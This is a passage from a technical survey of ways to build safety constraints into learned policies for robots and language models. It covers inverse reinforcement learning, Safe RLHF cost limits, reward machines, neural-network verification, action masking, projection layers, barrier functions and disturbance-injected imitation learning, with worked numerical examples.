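A designer can prove that a finite automaton is safe by checking that it has no forbidden transitions. A reward model only scores behaviour, so whether the robot obeys its safety rule depends on the scores, the environment and the search for a high-scoring policy.

### Learning a reward from people

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, build on a version by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. It assumes that the reward of a state s is a weighted sum of known features,

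R(s) = ω · f(s),

where each feature in f(s) lies between 0 and 1. One feature might measure how close the robot is to its charger. The learner has to find the weights ω, which form a vector of length at most 1.

A policy's expected features are the totals of each feature over an average run, with later steps counting for less. The learner estimates the expert's expected features from the demonstrations. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert outscores all the policies found so far by the largest margin, and computes the best policy for those weights. It can stop when a policy's expected features lie within a tolerance ε of the expert's. The two policies' scores then differ by at most ε under any permitted weights, so the learner performs nearly as well as the expert without having identified the expert's true reward.

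Developers of language models usually learn the reward from comparisons, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of such choices, puts the probability that they prefer response A to response B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A difference of 2 in the reward r therefore corresponds to an 88% chance of preferring the higher-scoring response. Developers fit r to the recorded choices, then train the language model to produce responses with a high r. Only differences in r affect the fit, so comparisons alone do not determine the score at which a response becomes unacceptable.

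### What safety could mean for a score

A reward model scores traces instead of accepting or rejecting them, so a designer cannot require that its language contain no violations. The nearest equivalent would be to require that every violating trace score lower than every safe one. In a deterministic environment, a perfect planner will then choose a safe trace whenever one exists. This guarantee fails when outcomes are random, because the planner chooses a policy by its expected score, and high-scoring safe runs can outweigh violations in that average.

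The designer could instead require that the highest-scoring policy never break the rule. But which policy scores highest depends on the building as well as the reward. Finding the best policy is also often impossible in complex environments, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. The planner will probably return an imperfect policy, so the reward must rank those correctly too.

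### A penalty sets a price

Suppose a safe route to the charger scores 4. A shorter route scores 10 but has a 5% chance of a violation, for which the designer subtracts 100. Its expected score is 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the planner chooses the shorter route.

A penalty above 120 would reverse this choice, but another building may offer a shortcut with a smaller risk. With a penalty of P and a probability of violation p, the risky route wins whenever 10 − pP > 4, or p < 6/P:

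| Penalty | The risky route wins if its risk is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0006% |

If the penalty for breaking a rule is 1,000, a robot may accept a 0.5% risk of breaking it each time it charges. If it charges daily, it will break the rule about twice a year.

A designer with a complete model of the building can avoid this. If no available route has a risk between zero and 0.1%, any penalty above 6,000 makes the safe route score highest. The designer has to repeat the calculation for every new building and needs accurate probabilities for rare events. An infinite penalty would make the calculation unnecessary, but if every route carries some risk, they all score minus infinity and the planner cannot choose the least dangerous.

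Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises more generally. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. If a Markov reward ranks policies in the same order as some rule for combining several objectives, then so does a weighted sum of the rewards for those objectives. Except in trivial cases, no weighted sum ranks policies by safety first and uses the task only to break ties, so no single Markov reward can express that rule. The same holds for maximising the task score subject to a minimum safety score.

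These results concern the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate show that any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. If a safe policy of this kind exists, some reward therefore makes it optimal, but the designer would need to know the policy before writing that reward.

They also consider requirements about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state", and find that a single Markov reward usually cannot express these either. Ramadge and Wonham's cat and mouse example includes a requirement like this, which the supervisor enforces by deleting states.

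### Why the reward needs memory

The robot's rule causes a separate difficulty, even when nothing is random. If the reward depends only on the current symbol, a charge earns the same after water as after carpet. The traces "w c g" and "c w g" contain the same symbols, so their total rewards are equal whatever values the designer chooses, although only the second breaks the rule. If later steps were discounted, the first trace would earn more only if water had a higher value than carpet.

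The reward must depend on whether the robot is wet, which the state of the safety automaton already records. A designer can run that automaton alongside the robot and give a reward of 200 for a charge in Dry but only 100 in Wet. An automaton that reads events and outputs rewards is called a reward machine, the subject of *Reward Machines* (2020). *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) addresses the inverse problem of recovering such a machine from behaviour.

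Memory makes it possible to express the rule as a penalty, but the robot can still break the rule and take the penalty. If the energy used to reach the nearest carpet takes 120 points off the score, drying off first scores 200 − 120 = 80, which is less than the 100 for charging wet.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies which tasks a reward without memory can describe. In one version of the question, the designer lists the acceptable policies and wants a reward that makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse. If a robot's state is only its position on a grid, no such reward exists for "always move in the same direction." A reward that also depended on the previous move could express it.

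A smaller example, with two states and two actions, shows why. A policy is acceptable if it takes each action in exactly one state, so two policies are acceptable. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so a policy that takes the same action in both states is also optimal, even though it is unacceptable. The reward cannot make the right action in one state depend on the action taken in the other.

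Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists. They tested it on a grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. Under the two policies they defined as acceptable, the agent is very cautious: next to the fire, it chooses a sideways move and relies on a slip to make progress. A learner trained with the algorithm's reward found one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a slightly different policy.

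That reward was designed for one known environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This supports Watanabe and colleagues' objection that learned rewards are fragile when the environment changes. Demonstrators often record data in one building and deploy the robot in another.

### Checking policies inside the learning loop

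Zhou and Li offer perhaps the best evidence that inverse reinforcement learning can produce safe behaviour. Their example is an 8 × 8 grid in which one move in five goes in a random direction. The expert's policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. They gave the learner 10,000 demonstrations, none of which entered an unsafe cell. With that much risk, this would happen only if somebody left out the failures, which is realistic because people tend to demonstrate successes.

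From these demonstrations, ordinary apprenticeship learning recovered the value of the goal but scored the unsafe cells much like their neighbours. Its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell. No demonstration showed what the expert was avoiding, so there was no information about how large the penalty should be.

Zhou and Li add a written requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic, which can state that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps must not exceed a limit. Their algorithm uses a number k between 0 and 1 to balance imitation against safety:

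1. Start with any policy that meets the limit, such as staying in the first cell, and put it on a list of safe policies. Run ordinary apprenticeship learning to get the first candidate.
2. Use a model checker to test whether the candidate meets the limit.
3. If it does, return it if it is close enough to the expert. Otherwise add it to the safe list and reset k to 1, so that the next search concentrates on imitation.
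4. If it does not, store a counterexample and lower k.
5. Choose new weights ω that separate the expert from the safe policies, with importance k, and the safe policies from the counterexamples, with importance 1 − k. Compute the best policy for these weights and return to step 2.

If k has almost fallen to the last value that gave a safe policy and the candidate still fails, the algorithm stops and returns the policy on the safe list that is closest to the expert.

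A counterexample here is a set of bad runs whose probabilities add up to more than the limit, because a policy that meets a limit of 5% can still produce a single bad run. The learner computes the expected features of this set and tries to avoid them, much as it tries to match the expert's features.

On the grid, the algorithm found a policy with 19.0% risk under a 20% limit, and one with 4.2% risk under a 5% limit. The reward it learned under the 20% limit also gave the unsafe cells low scores, so the counterexamples had supplied some of the missing information.

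A second experiment used a simulated cart that balances a pole for up to 200 steps. A violation occurs if the cart moves too far to one side while the pole leans too far the same way. All 2,000 demonstrations were safe.

| Policy | Risk of violation | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning alone | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Limit 25% | 9.3% | 136 |
| Limit 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
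| Limit 15% | 6.9% | 118 |
| Limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall, but tightening the limit from 30% to 10% did not consistently make the cart worse at balancing. The policy for the 10% limit was safer and balanced for longer than the one for 30%, so the algorithm does not always find the best policy that a limit allows.

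In a third experiment, a car had to build up momentum to climb out of a valley while obeying speed limits near both summits. With apprenticeship learning alone, the car broke the speed limits with probability 69.2% and took 54 steps to reach the top. With a 50% cap on that probability, it fell to 47.2% and the climb took 55 steps. With a 20% cap, the car never reached the top in the 66 steps available.

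### Where the guarantee attaches

Zhou and Li prove that the algorithm always returns a policy that meets the limit, provided it starts with one. This holds because the algorithm can return only policies that have passed the model checker. In the worst case, it returns the one it started with.

The proof does not depend on the reward. A bad choice of weights produces a bad candidate policy, which the model checker rejects. If somebody discards the checked policy and gives the learned reward to another planner in another building, the proof does not cover the resulting policy. Even in the same building, a planner that stops slightly short of the optimum could return an unsafe policy with nearly the same score.

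The guarantee also depends on the checker's model. For the cart and the car, Zhou and Li did not know the true dynamics and built the models from sampled data. They measured performance in 5,000 simulated runs, but the risks in the table come from the model. If the model is wrong, the true risk could exceed the limit.

### Repairing a learned reward

In *Model, Data and Reward Repair*, Ghosh, Jha and colleagues (2018) propose an approach closer to filtering afterwards. They learn a reward without the safety rule, check the resulting policy, and change the reward if the policy is unsafe.

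Their general method uses a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which a run's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. For a single rule, the repair multiplies the probability of every run that breaks the rule by e^−λ, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. As λ grows, this approaches conditioning on safety, the second way of repairing a filtered automaton, but some risk remains at any finite λ. For the automaton that ALERGIA learned without the rule, a repair with λ = 5 would reduce the probability of a violation from 22% to about 0.2%.

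The method then has to convert the repaired probabilities back into a reward that uses the same features as before. If none of those features records whether the robot is wet, no choice of weights can reproduce the repaired probabilities, and the guarantee is lost.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate reward repair on a car that has to overtake a van. The expert drives forward once, moves into the left lane, passes the van and returns to the right lane. The features are the lane, the distance from the nearest unsafe state and whether the car has reached its target. The learner infers weights of 0.38, 0.29 and 1.21 respectively from the expert's behaviour.

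The best policy for this reward changes lanes immediately. But if the car is still in the right lane directly behind the van, which is where the expert changed lanes, the policy drives into the van. Ghosh and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change in the weights that makes turning left better than driving forward in that position. Raising the weight on distance from 0.29 to 0.39 is enough, and the new best policy avoids the collision.

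The repair is easy to inspect because it changes only one number, but the designer had already found the dangerous position and knew the right action there. Choosing the smallest change also tends to leave the two actions with almost the same score, so a slightly different road or an imprecise planner could reverse the choice again. The repaired policy still needs to be checked in each new model.

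### Separate reward and cost models

For language models, Dai and colleagues introduced a separate model of harm in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They train a reward model r for helpfulness on one set of human comparisons and a cost model c for harmfulness on another. Comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies on the cost scale. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that people therefore also label each response safe or unsafe, and training pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and that of safe ones below it.

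The language model then has to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit d. Training maximises

r − λ(c − d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ as it proceeds. If the average cost is above d, λ rises and harm counts for more. If the cost is below d, λ falls. This adjustment matters because, as Skalse and Abate show, no single fixed reward ranks policies in the way a limit does.

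*BeaverTails* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, and compared the distribution of costs before and after training. Those costs came from a learned cost model, so the comparison measures harm only as far as its scores match human judgement.

### Why a limit on average cost is not a hard constraint

A hard constraint must hold for every response, whereas *Safe RLHF* limits the average cost. Because safe responses have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones. If 90 of 100 responses have a cost of −1 and the other ten have a cost of 9, the average is 0, so the model meets a limit of 0 although one response in ten is harmful. The average is also taken over prompts, so a model could meet the limit while responding harmfully to every request of one rare kind. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) accordingly describes limiting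 the expected cost as a relaxed problem.

If costs could never be negative and the limit were zero, limiting the average cost would impose a hard constraint, because non-negative numbers average zero only if they are all zero. But a language model normally gives every possible next word some probability above zero, so every harmful response remains possible, however unlikely. Constrained merging avoids this problem because the learned automaton has no transition for the forbidden step.

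The cost is also an estimate. Training searches for responses with a high reward and a low cost, and some of the responses it finds may score well only because the cost model is wrong about them. Whether people can learn a constraint reliably from data is a separate question. Finally, the algorithm only approximates the cost model's true average score, using a moving average of recent scores.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later methods that address some of these weaknesses. HC-RLHF (Chittepu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the limit on expected cost with a probabilistic guarantee that holds with high confidence. This helps with sampling error, but the guarantee still concerns a learned model's scores. RAD (Chittepu and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of cost instead of averages. It could rule out the example with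 ten harmful responses if the distribution it compares against contains fewer of them.

Other successors mainly change how the optimisation works. SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* is motivated by the memory and computation that *Safe RLHF* needs to train three models. Its convergence result concerns how well training solves the relaxed problem, which still constrains only an average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty, which again raises the question of how large a finite penalty has to be. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* still trades reward against cost, but does so while the language model generates its response, leaving the model's weights unchanged. An operator could then adjust the trade-off without retraining.

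### Planning inside a safe automaton

Watanabe and colleagues also have their planner optimise scores, yet the safety guarantee still holds. They combine the learned automaton with their game between the robot and its surroundings. Each position in the combined game includes the states of both players and the automaton. A move exists only if the automaton has a transition for the symbol that the move would produce.

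Each move has an energy cost and a preference cost, which is the negative logarithm of the arrow's learned probability. The preference costs along a run, including the one for stopping, add up to the negative logarithm of the whole trace's probability. In the automaton that ALERGIA learned under the rule, "g" has a preference cost of 0.34 and "w c g" has one of 1.59. A planner may choose "w c g" if it saves enough energy. It can never choose "w g", however much energy that would save, because the game contains no such move.

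If the surroundings can always prevent the robot from finishing, the planner computes an infinite cost for the starting position, so the operator knows that no plan is guaranteed to succeed. A planner that maximises an expected score would instead choose the plan with the best expected score, even though it could fail.

A designer could replace the preference cost with the output of a learned reward model and keep the guarantee. The reward model would only choose among runs that the automaton permits, so an error in it could make the robot slow or wasteful but could not make it charge while wet. This works only if someone can write the safety rule in terms of observable symbols. An operator can build an automaton that rejects every response containing a particular account number, but nobody has one that accepts exactly the harmless responses, which is why *Safe RLHF* has to learn its cost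 model from human judgements.

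## How constraints are built into neural policies learned from demonstrations

Many learning robots run a neural policy instead of an automaton or a planner. A neural policy is a neural network that maps observations, such as distance readings or camera images, directly to actions. The simplest way to learn one from demonstrations is behaviour cloning. Training makes thousands of adjustments to the network's weights, called gradient steps, so that its output for each recorded observation moves closer to what the demonstrator did.

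Refusing an unsafe gradient step is much harder than refusing an unsafe merge. A merge changes one part of an automaton, and comparing two labels is enough to show that it is safe. A gradient step slightly changes all the weights, which changes the network's output on nearly every input, including inputs that no demonstration contains. For example, a step that improves the robot's driving on carpet may also raise the score the network gives to charging while wet.

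Constrained merging also starts from a safe automaton, the prefix tree, and only has to keep it safe. A neural network starts with random weights and may well break the rule before training, so a learner that rejects an update may have no safe network to return to.

### What refusing an unsafe step would take

Suppose the robot's network receives a flag, 1 for wet and 0 for dry, and other sensor readings. The network scores each action, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. To refuse unsafe training steps, the learner would have to prove after each step that charging never gets the highest score when the flag is 1, whatever the other readings are. Testing a sample of readings cannot prove this.

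Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, even for simple rules. Their proof concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, x). One half of it is easy, because anyone can confirm a proposed violation by running the network on it. For the other half, they turn any 3-SAT problem, a standard hard problem in logic, into a network. A clause such as "p or q or r", with 1 for true and 0 for false, becomes

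1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r)),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the sum reaches n only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast method for checking networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

The difficulty is the number of cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations. Katz and colleagues wrote an algorithm that splits into cases only when it has to. They often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest.

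"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests its algorithm on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. One property concerns the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The algorithm proved this property for 41 networks in a total of 394,517 seconds, or about 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. At that speed, checking a network after each of 10,000 gradient steps would take about three years.

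### What verifiers can settle today

The best current verifiers calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's output over a whole region of inputs, and split the region when the bounds are too loose. For example, a network might output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each unit outputs at most 1, so adding the two maximums gives an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5. If the verifier considers x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately, one unit outputs 0 in each case and the upper bound falls to 1.

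Developers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108. Participants propose the benchmarks and vote on which to include, so these figures are not success rates for networks in general.

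The questions also vary greatly in how much of a network's behaviour they cover:

| Benchmark | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | A safety certificate holds for every state of a control system with two to six variables |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is right throughout a range of encounters |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
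| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same if the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre |

The properties checked for the larger networks here each cover a tiny neighbourhood of one image. A rule such as "never charge while wet" covers every image a wet robot might see, which makes it closer to the properties checked in cersyve, whose networks have a few thousand parameters.

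For the collision-avoidance networks, the competition now allows about two minutes per question on average. At that rate, checking one property of a small network at each of 10,000 gradient steps could still take nearly two weeks. The tools can also give wrong answers, and the organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Katz and colleagues had already warned that they could not guarantee their own results because of rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic.

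Designers therefore seldom try to refuse individual steps. The alternatives differ in what they guarantee and in what the designer has to know.

### Masking forbidden actions

If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, a mask can delete the forbidden ones before the robot chooses. Suppose the robot is wet and the network gives a score of 3 to charging, 1 to driving through water and 0.5 to crossing carpet. The usual conversion from scores to probabilities makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its score:

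| Action | Score | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 3 | 82% | 0 |
| w | 1 | 11% | 62% |
| c | 0.5 | 7% | 38% |

The masked policy never charges while wet, even if its network gives charging a high probability before masking. The designer needs sensors that reliably detect water and carpet, and the safety automaton, which runs alongside the policy and determines which actions to delete.

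Masking is local renormalisation applied to a network, so it has the same weaknesses, including dead ends. A designer can trim dead ends from an automaton in advance because its transitions show what can follow each action. A neural policy only outputs actions, so trimming requires a separate model of what follows them.

### Projecting an action onto the permitted set

For continuous actions such as a speed or a steering angle, a projection layer moves the network's output to a permitted value, because a mask cannot list all the forbidden values.

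Let y be the output vector, and suppose that the constraint is a · y ≤ b, where a and b may depend on the current input x. The nearest permitted output is

y − a × max(0, a · y − b) / ‖a‖².

The maximum is 0 when y already meets the constraint, so the layer leaves permitted outputs unchanged.

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give an example with two outputs, in which the first must be at least x times the second. This corresponds to a = (−1, x) and b = 0. Suppose that x = 1 and the network outputs (3, 5). Then:

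1. a · y = −3 + 5 = 2, so the output violates the constraint by 2.
2. ‖a‖² = 1 + 1 = 2, so the layer subtracts 2/2 = 1 times a.
3. The result is (3, 5) − (−1, 1) = (4, 4), which just meets the constraint.

If x were 2, the same output would violate the constraint by 7, and the layer would return (4.4, 2.2). The layer makes this correction without using the network's weights.

HardNet extends the idea to several constraints at once, written as l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where A is a matrix with one row per constraint and A, l and u may all depend on the input. The layer computes Ay and measures how far each entry lies outside its limits. It then multiplies these corrections by the pseudoinverse of A, which converts them into a change in y that brings every entry of Ay within its limits.

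This can be done with a single formula, without a search, if at least one permitted output exists for every input and the rows of A are linearly independent. Linear independence means that A can have no more rows than there are outputs. A robot with two outputs, speed and turning rate, could have two rows, each with an upper and a lower limit. If it had to avoid three obstacles at once and each needed its own row, the formula would not apply.

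With several constraints, the layer may also move the output further than necessary. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0, and the network outputs (1, −3). Only the first constraint fails, and the nearest permitted output is (0, −3). The layer keeps the sum at −2 while it corrects y₁, so it returns (0, −2), which is safe but changes y₂ unnecessarily.

Min and Azizan prove that a large enough network with a layer of this kind can approximate, as closely as desired, any function that meets the constraints. For a single constraint, this is because moving an output to the nearest permitted point never takes it further from a permitted target. Suitable weights therefore exist, though training may not find them.

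### Barrier functions

A permitted action can still leave the robot in a state from which it cannot avoid a violation. A car may obey the rule "do not touch the wall" while driving too fast to stop before hitting it. Barrier functions deal with this by limiting how quickly the robot may approach the boundary of the safe states.

Consider a robot x metres from a wall, which must stay at least one metre away. The network chooses the speed u towards the wall. Let b = x − 1 be the remaining margin, so that the robot is safe while b ≥ 0. The barrier condition is

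u ≤ p × b,

for some positive number p. With p = 1, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when it is 3 metres from the wall and at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1.5 metres away. If the network proposes 3 m/s at 3 metres, the layer reduces this to 2. The margin shrinks at a rate of at most p times its current size, so after t seconds it is still at least e^(−pt) times its original size and never reaches zero.

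*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) turns this condition into the last layer of a neural network. At each time step, the layer solves a small optimisation problem to choose the action that minimises a cost set by the earlier layers, subject to the barrier conditions and the limits of the motors. With one choice of cost, this gives the permitted action nearest to the network's proposal. Training adjusts the cost so that the chosen actions imitate those of an existing controller.

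BarrierNet also lets the network choose p from its observations, so that the robot can approach some obstacles faster than others. A fixed p often makes the robot slow down further from obstacles than necessary. Xiao and colleagues argue that the robot remains safe when p varies, since the condition protects the margin for every positive p. They apply the layer to traffic merging and to robot navigation around obstacles in two and three dimensions.

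The underlying theorem assumes that the condition holds at every moment, but a computer updates the action only at intervals. Suppose p = 2 and the robot updates its speed every 0.6 seconds. At 3 metres from the wall, the layer permits 4 m/s, so the robot can travel 2.4 metres before the next update and end up 0.6 metres from the wall, which breaks the rule. For this robot, keeping p below 1 divided by the length of the interval prevents the problem, so a learned p needs a cap of this kind.

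If the network controls acceleration instead of speed, the layer has to apply the idea twice. With both values of p equal to 1, the first condition limits the speed v to x − 1, and the second limits the acceleration towards the wall to (x − 1) − 2v. At 5 metres and 3 m/s, the limit is 4 − 6 = −2, so the robot has to brake at 2 m/s² or more. If it can brake at only 1 m/s², no permitted action exists, and no formula could keep it safe, because it needs 4.5 metres to stop and has only 4. A barrier function is therefore valid only if the motors and brakes can meet the condition from every state classified as safe, and the designer has to establish this beforehand.

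The designer must also know the system's equations of motion, which must be linear in the action apart from terms that depend only on the state. *BarrierNet* assumes this form, and *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls the assumption a significant limitation. For example, the turning rate of an aircraft on a runway depends on the tangent of its steering angle, so its equations do not have this form unless the designer treats the tangent, rather than the angle, as the action.

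Finally, the layer needs the obstacles' positions as input. Xiao and colleagues allow these to come from a separate tracking network. The layer then guarantees a safe distance from the positions that network outputs, which may not match the real ones.

### Training together with a verifier

If a designer cannot write down a barrier function, they can train a neural network to serve as one. The cersyve benchmark comes from software that uses such a network, called the certificate, in addition to the policy network for control tasks such as keeping a system within given limits. The certificate's output marks a region of states as safe. The verifier then has to prove, for every state in a bounded space, that the marked region contains no violations and that a system following the policy never leaves that region.

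The software combines the certificate, the policy and the equations of motion into one large network, so that an ordinary verifier can check them together. If the verifier finds a state where either property fails, the training program can use that state as a counterexample and continue. Zhou and Li used a similar loop for rewards, and the guarantee has the same form. It applies to the network that passed the last check, and training may never produce such a network.

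Xiao and colleagues object that verification during training cannot cover the whole state space and does not adapt when the surroundings change. The cersyve benchmark shows that complete coverage is now a realistic goal for systems with up to six variables. The objection about changing surroundings still holds, because moving an obstacle requires a new proof, whereas a barrier layer only needs the obstacle's new position.

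The proof's value also depends on how accurately the robot is modelled. In another benchmark, the verifier has to prove that a controller stabilises a drone flying in a vertical plane. To keep the problem simple, the benchmark's developers replaced the drone's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so a successful proof would show only that the controller stabilises the approximation.

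A related method, certified training, makes networks easier to verify. During training, the program estimates the worst output the network could give anywhere in a small region around each example, and adjusts the weights to improve it. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers that should give the same label when every colour value changes by up to 2/255. One network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could prove stability for 66.0%. A wider version labelled 85.4% correctly, but the verifier could prove stability for only 60.3%. It timed out after 1,000 seconds on 14.3% of the images, compared with 6.6% for the first network, and these extra timeouts could account for the whole drop in proven stability.

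Requiring more stability lowers accuracy. When the permitted change rose to 8/255, the first type of network labelled only 57.2% of images correctly, and the verifier could prove stability for 35.5%. These figures are for photographs, and a robot's policy may behave differently, but they show that a network can become more accurate and harder to verify at the same time.

### Distilling the network into a decision tree

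Instead of proving something about the network, a designer can train a simpler model to imitate it, check that model and run it on the robot. A decision tree is a natural choice because it consists of a finite list of tests. The robot's network might produce a tree like this:

```
battery below 5%?
  yes: charge
  no:  wet?
         yes: cross carpet
         no:  battery below 20%?
                yes: charge
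                no:  keep driving
```

To check the rule, a program visits each end point and collects the tests along its path. An end point where the robot charges is safe only if its path includes the answer "no" to "wet?". The second "charge" passes, but the first fails because a wet robot with 4% of its battery left would charge. The designer can add a test for water there and repeat the check, which takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

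This gives an exact guarantee about every step the tree chooses. The guarantee does not cover the original network, so the robot has to run the tree and loses any skill the tree failed to copy. A policy that needs many fine distinctions may also require a tree too large for people to inspect, though a program could still check it.

A designer can check a decision tree directly against a safety rule only if the tree's tests refer to quantities that appear in the rule. The check is easy if one of the inputs is a flag that shows whether the robot is wet. If the only input is a camera image and the tree tests the brightness of single pixels, the designer has no direct way to tell which paths through the tree a wet robot would follow. For a rule about collisions, the designer must also combine the tree with a model of how the robot moves.

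### Disturbing the demonstrator

The remaining methods leave the network unrestricted and change its training data. Behaviour cloning often fails because small errors carry the robot into situations that the demonstrator never entered. A skilled pilot stays well clear of obstacles, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from a near miss.

Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, create near misses on purpose:

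1. For every state, calculate how close the robot will come to a collision if it steers as well as possible against the worst disturbance.
2. At each moment of a demonstration, add a disturbance to the demonstrator's command, in the direction that brings the robot closest to danger. Choose its maximum strength at random, up to a limit.
3. Let the robot carry out the disturbed command, but record the command that the demonstrator gave.
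4. Train the network by ordinary behaviour cloning.

The demonstrator has to keep correcting the robot, and the network learns these corrections. Baert and colleagues called it dangerous to collect demonstrations of violations. Here the demonstrator only has to approach a violation, but this is still risky because even an expert may fail to recover if the disturbance is too strong.

Ciftci and colleagues first tested the method in two simulations. A wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and an aircraft had to stay on a runway using only a camera. The table shows how often the learned policies failed, with the limit on the disturbance given as a share of the largest steering command:

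| Task | Limit on disturbance | Failures | Cost of safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 20% | 19% | 2,975 |
| Wheeled robot | 40% | 11% | 3,089 |
| Wheeled robot | 60% | 7% | 3,156 |
| Aircraft | 10% | 66% | 9.5 |
| Aircraft | 30% | 63% | 12.6 |
| Aircraft | 50% | 11% | 14.1 |

The cost measures how well the robot did its task when it stayed safe, and its scale differs by task. Stronger disturbances made the policies safer but worse at the task, because more of the data came from unusual situations. Random disturbances did not improve safety, so the direction of the disturbance matters.

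They then had a person fly a small quadrotor between cylindrical obstacles and trained policies on five demonstrations from two layouts. They tested each policy five times in each of four layouts, two of them new. Ordinary behaviour cloning crashed in 11 of the 20 flights, while SAFE-GIL crashed in none. The difference is large, but 20 flights are too few to show that SAFE-GIL rarely crashes. If the flights were independent, a policy that crashed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 20 without a crash.

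The first step requires a model of the robot's motion and a description of the states that count as failures. An approximate model was good enough for the quadrotor, since errors in the model only make the disturbance less effective. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) reports that the calculation becomes impractical for systems with more than five or six variables.

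Their successor method needs only a simulator. At each moment it tries several hundred random sequences of commands, keeps those that stay furthest from danger, and averages them to approximate the best evasive manoeuvre. It then applies a disturbance in the opposite direction, for example steering right if the safest course begins with a left turn.

Qiu and colleagues checked this shortcut against the exact calculation on a simple simulated car. The mean squared error was 0.19, which they consider low. Both methods should push at full strength, 0.5 to the left or right, so each disagreement adds a squared error of 1. If they do, they push in opposite directions in about 19% of the states tested. The shortcut is therefore a rough guide, though it may still lead the demonstrator into useful situations.

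In the experiments, a simulated racing car that had learned from disturbed demonstrations drove an average of 68 metres on a new track before crashing or completing a lap, compared with 26 metres after ordinary behaviour cloning and 49 metres with Gaussian noise. In simulated flights through obstacles, a quadrotor stayed safe in 73% of runs instead of 41%. In a real room with the same layout, it completed 9 of 12 flights, compared with 3 for the ordinary policy.

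In the flights, the ordinary policy backed away correctly when it met an obstacle, but then kept flying backwards even when there was a clear way forward. Its training data contained little backward flight. The disturbed demonstrations contained much more, and the policy trained on them learned to retreat, turn and continue through the gap.

Neither method comes with a proof that the learned policy is safe. A quadrotor that fails in three flights out of twelve is better than one that fails in nine, but it is still not safe. The designer gives up the guarantee for a method that works with raw sensor readings and complicated robots, where the equations a barrier layer needs may not be available.

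### Limiting the average cost of robot models

Some robots run large neural networks whose inputs are camera images and written instructions, such as "put the knife in the drawer". Nobody has a short list of forbidden actions for such a robot, because whether a movement is dangerous depends on what the objects are and who is nearby.

A developer can instead let the robot practise in simulation, count the violations in each run, and train it to do its tasks while keeping the average count below a limit. *Safe RLHF* applies this kind of expected-cost constraint to language models. Training the robot this way requires a simulator that recognises violations, but it doesn't require equations of motion or a rule that the robot can evaluate while it acts.

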